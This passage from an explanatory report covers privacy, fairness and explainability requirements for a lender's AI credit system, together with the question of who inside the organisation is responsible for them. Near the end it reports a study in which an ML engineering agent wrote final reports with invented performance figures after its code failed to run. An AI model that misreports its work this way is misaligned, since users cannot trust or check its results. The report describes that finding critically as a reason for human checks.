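| Log and data-flow review | Compares the recorded traffic between components with the data-flow diagram | The traffic in that period matched the diagram | Rare flows, and what recipients do with the data |

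A membership-inference audit can disprove a claimed ε but cannot prove it. The auditor trains the model many times with a record and many times without it, and counts how often a test says that the record was present. Let T be the share of correct "present" verdicts among the runs with the record, and F the share of false ones among the runs without it. The definition of differential privacy requires T ≤ e^ε · F + δ, and therefore

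ε ≥ ln((T − δ) / F)

Suppose the test returns "present" in 8% of 5,000 runs with the record and in 1% of 5,000 runs without it. The formula then gives an ε of at least 2.1. Cautiously allowing for chance changes the rates to 7.2% and 1.3%, which still gives an ε of at least 1.7, so a claim of 0.5 must be false. Rates of 1.2% and 1% would be compatible with the claim, but a weak test could also produce them on a leaky model. Thousands of runs are practical for a small credit model but require far too much computation for a large language model.

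The auditor has to add or remove the record before the filters run, not immediately before training, because this can greatly change the result. In another experiment by Debenedetti and colleagues, on models without differential privacy, the best test detected 30.5% of the target records when there was no filter, with false alarms in 0.1% of cases. With a filter that deleted all copies, it detected 99.6%.

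The lender can test the rest of the product with canary records. It could invent an applicant whose employer has a unique name, send her application through every stage, and then search for that name in letters, error reports, logs, the files that employees export, and the next set of training data. The team has to mark canaries so they do not distort the lender's statistics or become real loans.

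A deletion test should include restoring a backup, because this can bring back records that the lender had deleted. The requirement also needs to list the records that the lender must keep by law, or the test will report them as failures. If the lender also promises to remove a person's influence from the credit model, it needs to retrain the model without her record or show that her influence was small from the start, because an empty search result is not enough evidence.

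The data-flow review is the least technical of these tests, and it can find problems that the others miss. For example, a developer might have started sending full credit applications to an outside service that collects error reports. The credit model would still pass its audit, and a canary would reveal the flow only if someone thought to search that service.

### Private data that enter while the system runs

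Training a language model with differential privacy does not protect data the model receives later. In a product, this data can include documents from a search component, memories of earlier sessions, and results from tools such as a database or an address register.

Suppose the lender gives its reviewers an assistant made of several agents. A coordinating agent calls another agent to verify an applicant's address. The second agent needs only her name and address, but the coordinator may send it the entire application. The note that reaches the reviewer could still be acceptable, so checking only that note would miss the unnecessary data sharing.

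El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, found this pattern in a medical system, where an agent that booked appointments passed on a patient's complete record. They then built a test of 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business. Each scenario has a set of private fields and a list of those the task requires. A leak occurs when a field that is not on the list appears in a channel, such as a message between agents, the shared memory, a request to a tool, or a log. The list can differ between channels, because an agent may need a fact that should never enter a log.

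The researchers tested five language models in 4,979 runs. The final answers leaked private fields in 43.2% of runs with a single agent and in 27.2% of runs with several agents. But in the runs with several agents, the messages between agents leaked private fields 68.8% of the time and the shared memory 46.7% of the time. Overall, 68.9% of these runs had a leak in at least one of the three places.

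El Yagoubi and colleagues say that an audit of final answers would miss 41.7% of violations. That figure is a share of all runs, the difference between the 68.9% that leaked and the 27.2% that the audit would catch. Among the runs that leaked, the audit would miss about 60%, which strengthens their point. However, a message between two agents of the same company does not necessarily expose anything to an outsider. The researchers count it as a violation because it breaks the principle of data minimisation and creates more copies that could leak. Part of their definition treats every private field as forbidden in internal messages, which raises the rate. The models date from 2024, so current ones may leak more or less often.

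The method is more useful to the lender than the percentages, because it turns data minimisation into an acceptance criterion. The product team can list the permitted fields for each channel:

| Channel | Permitted fields |
|---|---|
| Message to the address-checking agent | Name, address |
| Request to the outside address register | Address |
| Shared memory | Application number, stage reached |
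| Logs | Application number, time, tool used |
| Note to the reviewer | Result of the check, sources consulted |

The requirement could be that no other field appears in any channel in 3,000 test runs with invented applicants. If none does, the lender can be 95% confident that the true leak rate for applications of this kind is below about 0.1%. Searching for exact canary values is reliable but misses paraphrases such as "she earns just under forty thousand". El Yagoubi and colleagues therefore also extract structured fields and use a language model as a judge. The lender would have to compare the model's verdicts with those of people.

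Instructing the agents to respect privacy is a weak safeguard. According to El Yagoubi and colleagues, agents often disregard such instructions when they coordinate, and commercial filters mostly check what enters or leaves the system. The lender can instead use ordinary code to remove every field not on the list before delivering a message. The team must test whether the agents can still do their work, because the defences in the study could not fully protect internal channels without reducing the number of completed tasks.

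If the assistant looks for comparable past applications, the search component should likewise return only those that the reviewer may open, because the language model cannot repeat a document it never received. To test this, a tester can put a canary in an application that the reviewer may not open, then ask the assistant questions that closely match that application.

Some language models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Green and others (2025), cited by El Yagoubi and colleagues, found that this reasoning often contained private data even when the answer looked safe. If the lender stores the reasoning to investigate errors, it creates another copy of the application. A deletion request then has to cover that store as well as the agents' memory and the search index, so the data-flow diagram and the deletion test should include all three.

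## Conflicts between fairness, explainability and privacy

The lender may be able to meet each of its requirements separately but not all of them together. To compare selection rates for women and men, it has to collect data that the loan decision does not need. Differential privacy can make the credit model less accurate for small groups, and a detailed explanation can reveal information about other borrowers. These conflicts vary so much in size between products that the lender has to measure them in its own product.

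### Collecting protected attributes to test for bias

The GDPR treats ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation as special categories of data, which companies may process only on a few listed grounds. Sex and age are not special categories, so the lender can ask for them if it has an ordinary legal basis and a stated purpose. In the US, Regulation B generally forbids creditors to ask about race, religion, national origin or sex. Its exceptions include certain mortgages and voluntary tests of the creditor's own compliance.

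The Digital Omnibus, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), widened the EU exception for bias testing. The earlier rule, which van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, places in a clash between non-discrimination and data protection law, applied only to providers of high-risk systems. The new Article 4a of the AI Act also lets deployers, and providers of other AI systems, process special categories to detect and correct bias. All of them must meet six conditions:

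- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect them, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality duties, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
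- Its records state why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not do.

Article 4a is in a chapter of the Act that already applies, and according to a recital, providers should be able to use it to prepare for the high-risk rules. The lender can therefore rely on it now, a year before those rules apply to it. The EU's data protection authorities advised in January 2026 that such processing should remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, as the National Law Review reports, and the final text kept the strict necessity test. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reports that a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still in the legislative process in July.

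Under the ban on sharing, the lender may not send applicants' ethnicity to the supplier of the fraud screen, but it can test the screen itself by comparing the fraud scores of different ethnic groups. The deletion rule also makes long-term monitoring awkward, because the lender could keep only each quarter's totals and could not later break them down in a new way.

### Estimating a missing attribute

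A company without data on ethnicity can estimate it. A common US method, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has used to examine car lenders, combines a person's surname with where they live:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) · P(area | group)

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Hispanic, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If Hispanic people are twice as likely as others to live in her area, the odds that she is Hispanic rise to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The method assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each group.

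Estimation does not take the lender outside data protection law. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that data from which someone can infer a sensitive fact may themselves be special-category data. Estimates also contain errors, which can hide unfairness. Suppose two groups are equally large, the lender approves 60% of one and 54% of the other, and its requirement allows a gap of five points. The estimates put 10% of each group in the wrong group, and these errors are unrelated to who gets a loan. The measured rates are then

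0.9 · 60% + 0.1 · 54% = 59.4%

0.1 · 60% + 0.9 · 54% = 54.6%

The true gap of 6 points appears as 4.8, so the system passes. In general, for two groups of equal size, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e, where e is the error rate.

The distortion is worse when one group is much smaller. If the smaller group is 10% of applicants and the error rate is still 10%, half of the people labelled as belonging to it actually belong to the majority. The 6-point gap then appears to be 2.9 points.

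The lender can correct for this if it knows the error rate, for instance from a sample of applicants who volunteer their ethnicity. Dividing 4.8 by 0.8 restores the 6 points but also widens the margin of error by a quarter, so the test needs about 56% more applicants for the same precision. The correction fails if the errors are related to the outcome. For example, an estimate of ethnicity based on area may miss minority applicants who live in wealthier neighbourhoods, where most residents belong to the majority, and who are more likely to get a loan. Leaving them out of the minority's figures would exaggerate the gap.

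### Why differential privacy can cost small groups more

Differential privacy adds random noise, which matters more in a small group. If the lender publishes a count of defaults with ε = 0.5, the standard method changes the count by two people on average. That is negligible among 10,000 borrowers but nearly 7% of a group of 30. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) gives the general rule that the relative noise is proportional to 1/(εnp) for a group making up a share p of n people.

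Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, first showed in trained neural networks that differential privacy can reduce accuracy more for underrepresented groups. In one experiment, they trained a network to recognise handwritten digits but cut the training examples of "8" from 5,851 to 500. Without differential privacy, the network recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. With differential privacy (ε of about 6.2), it recognised 77% of the 8s and 98% of the 2s.

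The cause is the cap on each record's influence and the noise added after it. The rare 8s initially required changes to the network at least four times as large as the other digits did, so the cap removed more of what the network could learn from them. The noise then easily drowned out the two or three 8s in a typical batch of 256. With the cap alone, accuracy on the 8s was 93%, so most of the loss came from combining the cap with noise.

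Later studies found that the effect is common but not universal. In one test in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), accuracy fell by 7 percentage points for well-represented classes and by 68 for a rare one, but on two other datasets the minority did not always lose more. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025), Demelius, Kowald and colleagues retested six datasets with ε = 5. Overall accuracy fell on all six, and the accuracy gap between groups widened on four. The gap in selection rates, which is closer to what the lender's requirement measures, widened on only two of the five datasets where it applied.

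An earlier study suggested that the problem mostly disappears if developers choose the training settings specifically for the private model. Demelius and colleagues found that doing so always improved overall accuracy but did not reliably reduce the gaps. Trying many settings also reveals more about the training data, so the lender would have to count the trial runs against its privacy budget.

A private model can also appear fair because it performs badly for everyone. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without differential privacy on several public datasets. In one test on bank marketing data, accuracy for people with the favourable outcome fell by 43 points in the advantaged group and 55 in the disadvantaged one, to below 5% in both. Accuracy rose for people with the unfavourable outcome because the private model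 predicted that outcome for almost everyone. The paper emphasises losses for underrepresented groups, but its figures show the largest losses among people with the favourable outcome in both groups. A credit model like this would refuse nearly everyone who could repay, yet it might pass a test that measured only the gap between groups.

Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, also found that a narrow gap between groups can come with poor accuracy, in this case in models that read chest X-rays. At ε of at most 1, the model with the narrowest gap between age groups, 3.6 points, did little better than guessing. The best model was pretrained on other chest X-rays. Differential privacy widened its age gap only from 3.9 to 4.4 points, and that model was the most accurate for the worst-off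 group. The lender should therefore set a minimum accuracy for each group as well as a maximum gap.

Giving up differential privacy would not necessarily help small groups, because their records are also the easiest to detect in a model's training data. Suleymanov and colleagues explain that in a small group, each person makes up a larger share of what the model learns about the group. They did not find that making a model fairer generally exposes its training data more. Other training methods may also reduce the conflict. *SoK* (2023), a survey of how the three qualities interact, describes a method that trains separate models on different parts of the data and adds noise to their votes. In one study, this method produced smaller disparities than the usual one at similar levels of privacy.

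Some models can be both private and fair with little loss of accuracy. In *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, an ordinary neural network had an accuracy of 84.1% and a gap between groups of 0.131, while a version built to be both private (ε = 0.1) and fair had an accuracy of 83.0% and a gap of 0.048. But for a simpler statistical model, the same combination reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 74.9%.

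### What explanations reveal

A model often behaves slightly differently on records it was trained on, especially if it has fitted its training data too closely. An explanation tells an outsider more about that behaviour than the decision alone. *Explanations Leak* (2026) notes that explanations can therefore make it easier to tell whether someone's record was in the training data. According to *DeepLeak* (2026), researchers have also inferred sensitive attributes such as race and gender from explanations, and reconstructed a model's inputs from Shapley values.

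The privacy risk depends on the kind of explanation. Some methods show the training records most relevant to a decision. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of this research, describes this as a direct breach of privacy. For example, the lender would reveal a training record if its letter said that a 52-year-old dentist with the same income had received a loan. Methods that test the model on artificially altered inputs appear to leak less information, but their explanations may be less accurate.

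How much an explanation reveals also depends on who can get it and how often. A letter with two reasons, sent once per application, reveals little to an outsider. A website that returned exact Shapley values for any number of invented applications would reveal much more, and could help a competitor copy the model. The lender can limit repeated queries and give detailed values only to reviewers and auditors. It cannot protect privacy by withholding the reasons for a refusal, because the law entitles applicants to them. Stored Shapley values need the same access limits and deletion dates as the applications, since someone may be able to infer applicants' data from them.

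Training the credit model with differential privacy protects borrowers' records even when the lender explains its decisions, provided the explanations use nothing else from the training data. SHAP often breaks this condition because its default values are averages of real records. The lender could use fixed defaults or calculate the averages with differential privacy. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks through explanations, warns against claiming more for a defence than its guarantee covers. Differential privacy for borrowers, for example, does not stop anyone from copying the model.

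### Auditing without seeing the model

An outside auditor may need to check the credit model although the lender wants to keep it secret and may not share data on applicants' ethnicity. A zero-knowledge proof could help. It is a cryptographic method by which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the usual form, the lender proves that it knows a secret w for which

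C(x, w) = y

Here C is an agreed calculation, x and y are public, and w stays hidden. For a credit model, w contains the model's parameters and the applications. The public values include a digital fingerprint of the model, which changes if anyone alters the model, and a fingerprint of the approved test applications.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for producing such proofs as part of normal software work. Its main example is a financial institution that must show that its credit scores come from an approved model. On a small neural network for a public German credit dataset, producing a proof for one applicant took about 0.74 seconds and checking it took about 0.15 seconds. Calculating the score takes about seven millionths of a second, so producing the proof is roughly 100,000 times slower. This is still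 practical for an occasional audit, because proofs for 10,000 applicants would take about two hours.

The proof shows that a particular model produced a particular score from an approved input, but not that the lender uses this model for real applicants. Scaramuzza and colleagues compare the danger to Volkswagen's cars, whose software behaved differently during emissions tests. Showing which model is running requires separate evidence, such as signed logs or special hardware. The proof also applies to a version of the model with rounded numbers, so the result could differ from the original model's for an applicant very close to the threshold.

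The researchers also did not prove that the model was fair. They left proofs about the fairness of datasets to future work, although they cited an earlier system that checks fairness measures on encrypted data. Even a proof that the credit model met a fairness limit would cover only that component. The lender would also need a new proof after every retraining, because the model's fingerprint would change.

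### Recording a trade-off

The NFR framework, which Lawrence Chung, John Mylopoulos and colleagues developed in the 1990s, is a simple way to diagram such conflicts. Contribution links, labelled "make", "help", "hurt" or "break", connect each design option to the qualities it affects. In the lender's diagram, differential privacy would help privacy and hurt accuracy for small groups. The diagram shows the conflict early, but not whether "hurt" means that accuracy falls by half a point or by twenty points.

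The decision therefore needs a written record with measurements. Scaramuzza and colleagues use one to document the choice of a proof method. It states the audit's purpose, the path to the decision, the chosen method, which desirable properties it has, and why the missing ones are acceptable. The lender could adapt this record as follows (the figures are invented).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How should the lender protect borrowers' records in the credit model? |
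| Options considered | A: no differential privacy. B: a total ε of at most 1.5. C: the same limit, with a simpler model that uses 12 inputs instead of 60 |
| Accuracy, all borrowers | A: 90%. B: 88%. C: 88% |
| Accuracy, self-employed borrowers | A: 86%. B: 77%. C: 83% |
| Ratio of selection rates, women to men | A: 0.94. B: 0.91. C: 0.93 |
| Evidence | Past loans, including 1,000 to self-employed people, and a replay of 5,000 applications from each sex |
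| Decision and reason | C. Option A breaks the privacy requirement, and the confidence interval for B's ratio extends below 0.90 |
| Decided by | The head of personal loans, after consulting the data protection officer. The model team preferred A |
| Revisit | After 12 months, or sooner if accuracy for self-employed borrowers falls below 80%, the law changes or a better training method appears |

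Options B and C have the same overall accuracy, so a record with only that figure would omit the main reason to prefer C. Keeping the rejected options and the model team's objection is also useful because, if a new training method appears, the lender can rerun option B on the same test data and see whether the reason for rejecting it still holds.

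## Who is responsible inside the organisation

The lender's record of its trade-off names the head of personal loans as the person who decided. Naming her makes little difference if nobody sends her the test results or she cannot stop a release.

### Four kinds of responsibility

"Responsible" can mean at least four things. The responsible person may be whoever does the work of running the tests and fixing the faults. It may be whoever owns the requirement, and so decides what it demands, keeps it up to date and makes sure that a failed test has consequences. It may be whoever has the authority to block a release or withdraw a version already in use. Or it may be whoever answers for harm, by explaining to an applicant, a regulator or the board what went wrong and putting it right. The lender is legally answerable as a company, but a person has to give the explanation and see that the harm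 is put right on its behalf.

Suppose the quarterly check gives a selection-rate ratio of 0.88, below the required 0.90. A data scientist calculates the ratio because she has access to the logs. The credit model passed its own test, so she mentions the figure in a monthly report and takes no further action. The head of personal loans owns the requirement but reads only the report's summary. The head of technology controls releases, and his bonus depends on delivering them on time. The compliance officer will have to answer the regulator's questions, but she first hears of the figure when a customer complains. Although all four have done what their jobs require, the system has refused loans to women who could afford them for another quarter.

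Sending the report to the right person would not be enough. If the head of personal loans reads it but has no power over releases, the next version will still go out even if she objects. The head of technology may be able to waive a failed test, but doing so has no consequences for him if he never has to face the applicants.

*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, includes a checklist for assigning responsibility. An organisation should document who is responsible for decisions, approvals, incident response and monitoring for signs of harm. It should also have a procedure for settling disputes about responsibility, and make sure that updates, handovers and reorganisations leave no gaps. For example, if the head of personal loans leaves and no one tells her successor about the fairness requirement, its documented owner may be someone who doesn't know it exists.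 *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, adds that organisations should assign accountability before deployment rather than reconstruct it after an incident.

### How the order of work loses requirements

*Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 45 practitioners from 28 organisations, ranging from start-ups to large technology companies. About half of the practitioners worked mainly on machine learning, and the others included software engineers, managers and domain experts. The organisations differed in when they worked out the requirements for the product and for the model.

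Thirteen organisations built the model first and a product around it later. The model's abilities shaped the product's requirements, and where there were two teams, the product team joined late and had little bargaining power. A system-level requirement is hard to write at the start of such a project because there is no system yet. If the lender worked this way, its data scientists might spend six months tuning a credit model before anyone thought about the refusal letter. The product team might then find that it could not get specific reasons from the model and have to choose between a vague letter and an expensive delay.

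Another 13 organisations started with the product and added a model to it. They could in principle derive the model's requirements from the product's, but often failed to pass them on clearly. One participant said that his model team did not know which situations the model was meant for, so it could not decide which data were relevant. For a lender that previously relied on loan officers, the old requirements may not even mention selection rates.

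The remaining two organisations developed the model and the product in parallel. They reported fewer problems, because data scientists took part in negotiating the product's requirements and could reject unrealistic ones early. Two organisations are too few to establish that parallel development is better. It can also leave the teams working to different requirements, for example if the product team changes the rule for referring cases to a reviewer while the model team is still testing against the old one.

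Whatever the order of development, model teams mostly received requirements about accuracy. Only two participants from model teams reported receiving fairness requirements, and nine participants said that fairness was not yet a concern for them. Fifteen participants mentioned privacy and data security requirements, typically because the law or the owner of the data imposed them. Usually nobody outside the model team insisted on fairness in this way. The paper is less clear about explainability, which it lists among the constraints that product-first organisations often set but later says nobody required.

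Often nobody was responsible for testing the whole product. Some participants from model teams said their job ended once they had delivered a model and measured its accuracy. In several organisations the product team had not planned to test the complete system either, or tested it only occasionally. Some companies gave the task to an existing quality-assurance department that had never tested machine learning. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any data from the running product, and without that data the lender could not calculate its quarterly ratio.

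The interviews took place in 2021 or earlier, included few managers and no clients, and in several organisations covered only one person. They are better evidence of how requirements get lost than of how often this happens.

### Who checks, and who writes the requirements

In an appendix, Nahar, Zhou and colleagues set out who should check fairness, privacy and accountability, a heading that also covers explainability. Data scientists lead the checks on components. They test the model's fairness, restrict the use of protected attributes, choose explainable algorithms and track versions. They consult domain experts, the legal department, managers and testers. Testers lead the checks on the whole system, including whether it is fair and whether someone can explain its outputs. They consult the same groups, as well as data scientists, software engineers and the people who operate the system.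 The main text recommends more broadly that the product team take responsibility for product quality and system testing.

This division of the work is sensible, but it comes from the scheme the researchers used to analyse their interviews, and they did not test it in a company. It also does not specify who owns each requirement or who can block a release. A tester at the lender can show that reviewers refuse too many women, but she cannot change the reviewers' instructions or give them more time per case.

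In practice, project leaders and data scientists handle requirements more often than requirements engineers do. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 188 practitioners in 25 countries, conducted in early 2022. Asked who dealt with requirements in their projects, 56% named project leaders, 55% data scientists, 30% business analysts and 11% requirements engineers. Requirements were most often recorded in notebooks, which are interactive documents where data scientists combine code, results and comments. Notebooks accounted for 37% of answers and user stories for 36%, while 17% of respondents said that nobody documented the requirements.

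The paper gives confidence intervals about half a percentage point wide for the two largest figures, but with 170 answers the usual margin of error is more than seven points either way. The survey reached many respondents through the researchers' industry partners. A third of those who stated their main role were data scientists and only two were requirements engineers, which may have affected the answers. Still, the gap in the answers between data scientists and requirements engineers is too large for sampling error alone to explain.

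A data scientist who writes requirements in a notebook will naturally write about what she can measure there, such as the model's error rates. The notebook has no data on the reviewer's decisions or the wording of the letter. A project leader sees more of the product but has a deadline, which gives them a reason to prefer a threshold the current model already meets.

Someone also has to decide what a fairness requirement means in a particular product. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, asked 26 practitioners who does this. Nine named technical and domain experts, seven described cross-functional teams, and four mentioned managers or other leaders. In one project a supervisor looked into fairness concerns and assigned tasks, while in another the developers met the finance department to agree on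 which attributes to exclude. The researchers conclude that practitioners mostly make these decisions with little direction from above. Ten participants reported no official documentation of fairness requirements, so a new manager there might not be able to learn what earlier managers had decided or why.

### Whom practitioners hold accountable

In interviews, many developers find it hard to name anyone who is responsible for the effects of AI. One developer in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) described AI systems as "bits on bits on bits on bits", with so many layers that responsibility spreads among them. Another said in 2021 that responsibility did not necessarily lie with any specific group, but also thought that only developers who knew the data pipeline could remove a bias. A third insisted in 2023 that developers could not blame the data.

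Some professionals interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) said that company departments did not want to be responsible for AI compliance and thought another department should handle it, especially the documentation. Some participants were certain that the provider of an AI system is ultimately accountable, whoever built its parts.

Practitioners often pass responsibility to a person later in the process. Five interviewees in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (2021) accepted that their models might be biased but thought they could deploy them safely, because a human could override or stop using them. The paper calls this "deferred responsibility" and reports that practitioners who relied on human judgement felt less need to consider possible harms. At the lender, this reasoning would fail for every applicant the system refuses automatically, because no reviewer sees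 those cases, and the reviewer of a borderline case may assume that the data scientists have already checked the score for bias.

Many people say everyone is responsible, and there is a good argument for this. Unfairness can enter through the form, the data, a fixed rule or a reviewer's habits, and no single person sees all of them. Naming one owner may also encourage everyone else to stop looking for unfairness.

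The evidence suggests that practitioners often share a sense of responsibility, but that this does not settle who decides. Murali Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven practitioners and surveyed 51 for *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*. Most respondents felt highly responsible for the ethical implications of their software, but the researchers found that professionals often did not know how much power each role had over decisions. Two thirds of respondents rated collaboration between disciplines as important or extremely critical, yet about 30% never worked with experts in fields such as ethics or law. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, a participant who had served on the AI ethics committee of a large international organisation described the refusal to attribute responsibility as an obstacle to progress.

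This evidence is self-reported, and people tend to describe their own sense of duty generously. Half of the 51 respondents worked in general software development. No study here compares the products of organisations that share responsibility with those of organisations that assign it. Sharing and assigning responsibility are compatible, though, since the lender can expect every employee to report a suspected problem and still name one person who must decide what to do about it.

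### A central team, embedded specialists or a product owner

Companies have begun to create jobs for this work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners. In the earlier studies, individual advocates often took up fairness or transparency on their own initiative. Studies since 2023 describe dedicated engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. However, a few studies of regulated fields, including finance, found that organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it.

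A central responsible-AI team can gather scarce expertise, apply the same standards to every product and judge a release without depending on its sales. Murali Rani and colleagues recommend a related arrangement, an ethical review board that follows a project throughout its life. One of the experts who commented on their findings, the technology chief of a seven-person healthcare company, thought such boards were more feasible in large organisations. But a central team is far from the daily work. At the lender, it might review the credit model once a year and never hear that someone had added the fraud score as an input. It can also give other departments an excuse to treat fairness as somebody else's job.

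Specialists inside the product and model teams would notice the new input. They can also coordinate work across disciplines, as designers and programme managers already do in some of the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed. Murali Rani and colleagues want more professionals to combine technical and ethical expertise, but the experts they consulted were doubtful about making this compulsory. One said that not every engineer would want the training, and another that doing both jobs well is hard. The technology chief thought it more practical for engineers to know the basic principles and whom to ask. Specialists inside a team also usually report to the manager whose release they may have to criticise.

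The case for product ownership is that the head of personal loans can change the form, the approval rules, the reviewers' workload and the letter, and can ask for a different model. Nobody in a central team or a model team controls all of these, so only she can meet a requirement about final decisions. But she also has lending targets. If a fairer system approves fewer profitable loans or takes three months longer to build, she is a poor choice as the only judge of whether it is fair enough.

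The lender therefore needs a combination in which the head of personal loans owns the system-level requirements for fairness and explainability, specialists in the teams help with the tests, and someone outside her department can block a release. This could be a central team in a large bank or the chief risk officer in a small lender. If the chief executive can overrule the chief risk officer, the lender should require a written reason and tell the board. Because the quarterly check finds problems only after release, the chief risk officer should also be able to stop a version that is already running, by restoring the previous one or sending more cases to reviewers.

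There is not enough evidence to rank these arrangements. Only two of the 161 papers in the review by Deng and colleagues ran controlled experiments, and most relied on interviews.

### Does the make-up of the team matter?

The risks an organisation notices may depend on who sets its priorities. In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) tested this with 54 software students working in pairs. Each pair set priorities for a fictional financial institution that planned to use AI to approve loans. In 13 pairs at least one student identified as LGBTQIA+, and in the other 14 both identified as heterosexual. The researchers formed the pairs at random and asked about sexual orientation only after the task.

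The pairs rated 24 proposed features from 1 (do not implement) to 4 (high priority). Eight features promoted fairness, such as considering other data about customers with a short credit history. Eight threatened it, such as giving extra scrutiny to applicants from low-income neighbourhoods. The other eight were neutral.

| Average per pair | LGBTQ-diverse pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness-promoting features given top priority (of 8) | 1.69 | 2.21 |
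| Fairness-threatening features rejected (of 8) | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Both kinds of fair decision together (of 16) | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Clear mistakes, such as rejecting a fairness-promoting feature (of 16) | 2.15 | 2.29 |

These numbers do not fully support the title. The diverse pairs rejected about one more harmful feature each, but the other pairs gave top priority to more of the helpful ones. The combined difference is 0.42 decisions out of 16, and the researchers did not test it for statistical significance because there were too few pairs. The diverse pairs may also have given lower ratings in general, which would produce both differences. In their written reasons, the diverse pairs did refer more to inclusion, while the other pairs wrote more about balancing profit with social concerns.

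Both kinds of pair gave top priority to only about two of the eight features that promoted fairness, so this experiment gives the lender no reason to rely on a mixed team instead of a written requirement. A mixed team may still be worth having for other reasons.

### When an AI agent builds the model

Some companies now use machine learning engineering agents, which are AI systems that take raw data and a plain-language description of a task, then write, run and improve the code that trains a model. The head of personal loans could use one to produce a credit model without a data scientist. She would be responsible for the requirement but unable to check whether the model met it. Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026), in *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, call this a "responsibility gap".

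Researchers tested whether two agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero, could build models that recognise skin cancer equally well on light and dark skin. They gave the agents about 17,000 images labelled with skin tone and tested the resulting models on 656 other images. Each agent ran seven times with each of four versions of the instructions. The first version did not mention fairness. The second added a request to be fair across skin tones, the third also included a measure of fairness, and the fourth also listed suitable techniques.

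The measure of fairness was the gap in AUC between skin tones. AUC is the probability that a model gives a random malignant case a higher score than a random benign one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. More detailed instructions changed the agents' code but did not reliably make the models fairer. When AIDE was asked only to be fair, none of its seven programs measured fairness or read the skin-tone labels. When the instructions specified a measure, three measured it correctly and tried to improve the result. When the instructions also listed techniques, all seven did, usually by giving more weight to images of rarer skin tones. The gap still did not shrink, because the models often did little better than guessing on the darkest skin, and reweighting could not fix that. Models designed by human experts were more accurate and fairer.

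When asked for fairness, MLZero used skin tone as an input to the model. A similar agent at the lender might try to make the credit model fair by adding the applicant's sex, which could be unlawful discrimination. A software fault stopped some of AIDE's programs from running, but AIDE still wrote final reports for those runs, with invented performance figures.

The agents used language models from 2025, such as GPT-4.1, and the study covered one task. Current agents are much more capable, so the scores are a poor guide to how they would perform. Agents' reports still need checking, whatever the scores, because a user without technical knowledge cannot tell a true report from an invented one.

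A data scientist therefore has to check the agent's work as she would a colleague's. She should read the code to see which attributes it uses, run it again herself, and measure the result on data the agent has never seen, with test code the agent did not write. The leader of the model team should then approve the component, and the testers should run the system tests as usual. If the lender no longer employs a data scientist, it has to hire an outside one for this check, because neither the head of personal loans nor the agent can take her place.

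### Responsibilities in the loan system

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses a responsibility matrix with groups of people on one axis and stages of a system's life on the other. It leaves the cells empty because the right entries depend on the system. For the loan system, a row for each requirement is more useful, since one stage can involve requirements with different owners.

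In the table below, the leader of the model team owns the credit model's requirements, and the test lead in the product team can refuse to accept a model that fails them. The head of operations owns the system-level privacy requirements because he controls the databases, the backups and the supplier's contract. The data protection officer advises on these requirements but does not own them, since the GDPR bars that officer from having conflicting duties. The fraud screen needs similar entries, and the manager of the supplier's contract should own its requirements. The same person answers for harm at component and system level, because a fault in the model can affect applicants only through the product.

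| Requirement | Does the checks | Owns the requirement | Can block or withdraw a release | Answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness, component: the credit model is as accurate for women as for men | Data scientists, with legal advice on protected attributes | Model team leader | Test lead | Head of personal loans |
| Fairness, system: women and men who can afford a loan have similar selection rates | Testers, with a data scientist and the reviewers' manager | Head of personal loans | Chief risk officer | Head of personal loans |
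| Explainability, component: the credit model returns the factors behind each score | Data scientists | Model team leader | Test lead | Head of personal loans |
| Explainability, system: letters give the actual reasons, and applicants understand them | Testers, with legal staff and outside readers | Head of personal loans | Chief risk officer | Head of personal loans |
| Privacy, component: the credit model stays within its privacy budget | A data scientist who did not train the model | Model team leader | Test lead | Head of operations |
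| Privacy, system: access, deletion and data flows follow the written limits | Testers, with advice from the data protection officer | Head of operations | Chief risk officer | Head of operations |

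## What studies find when they compare stated requirements with practice

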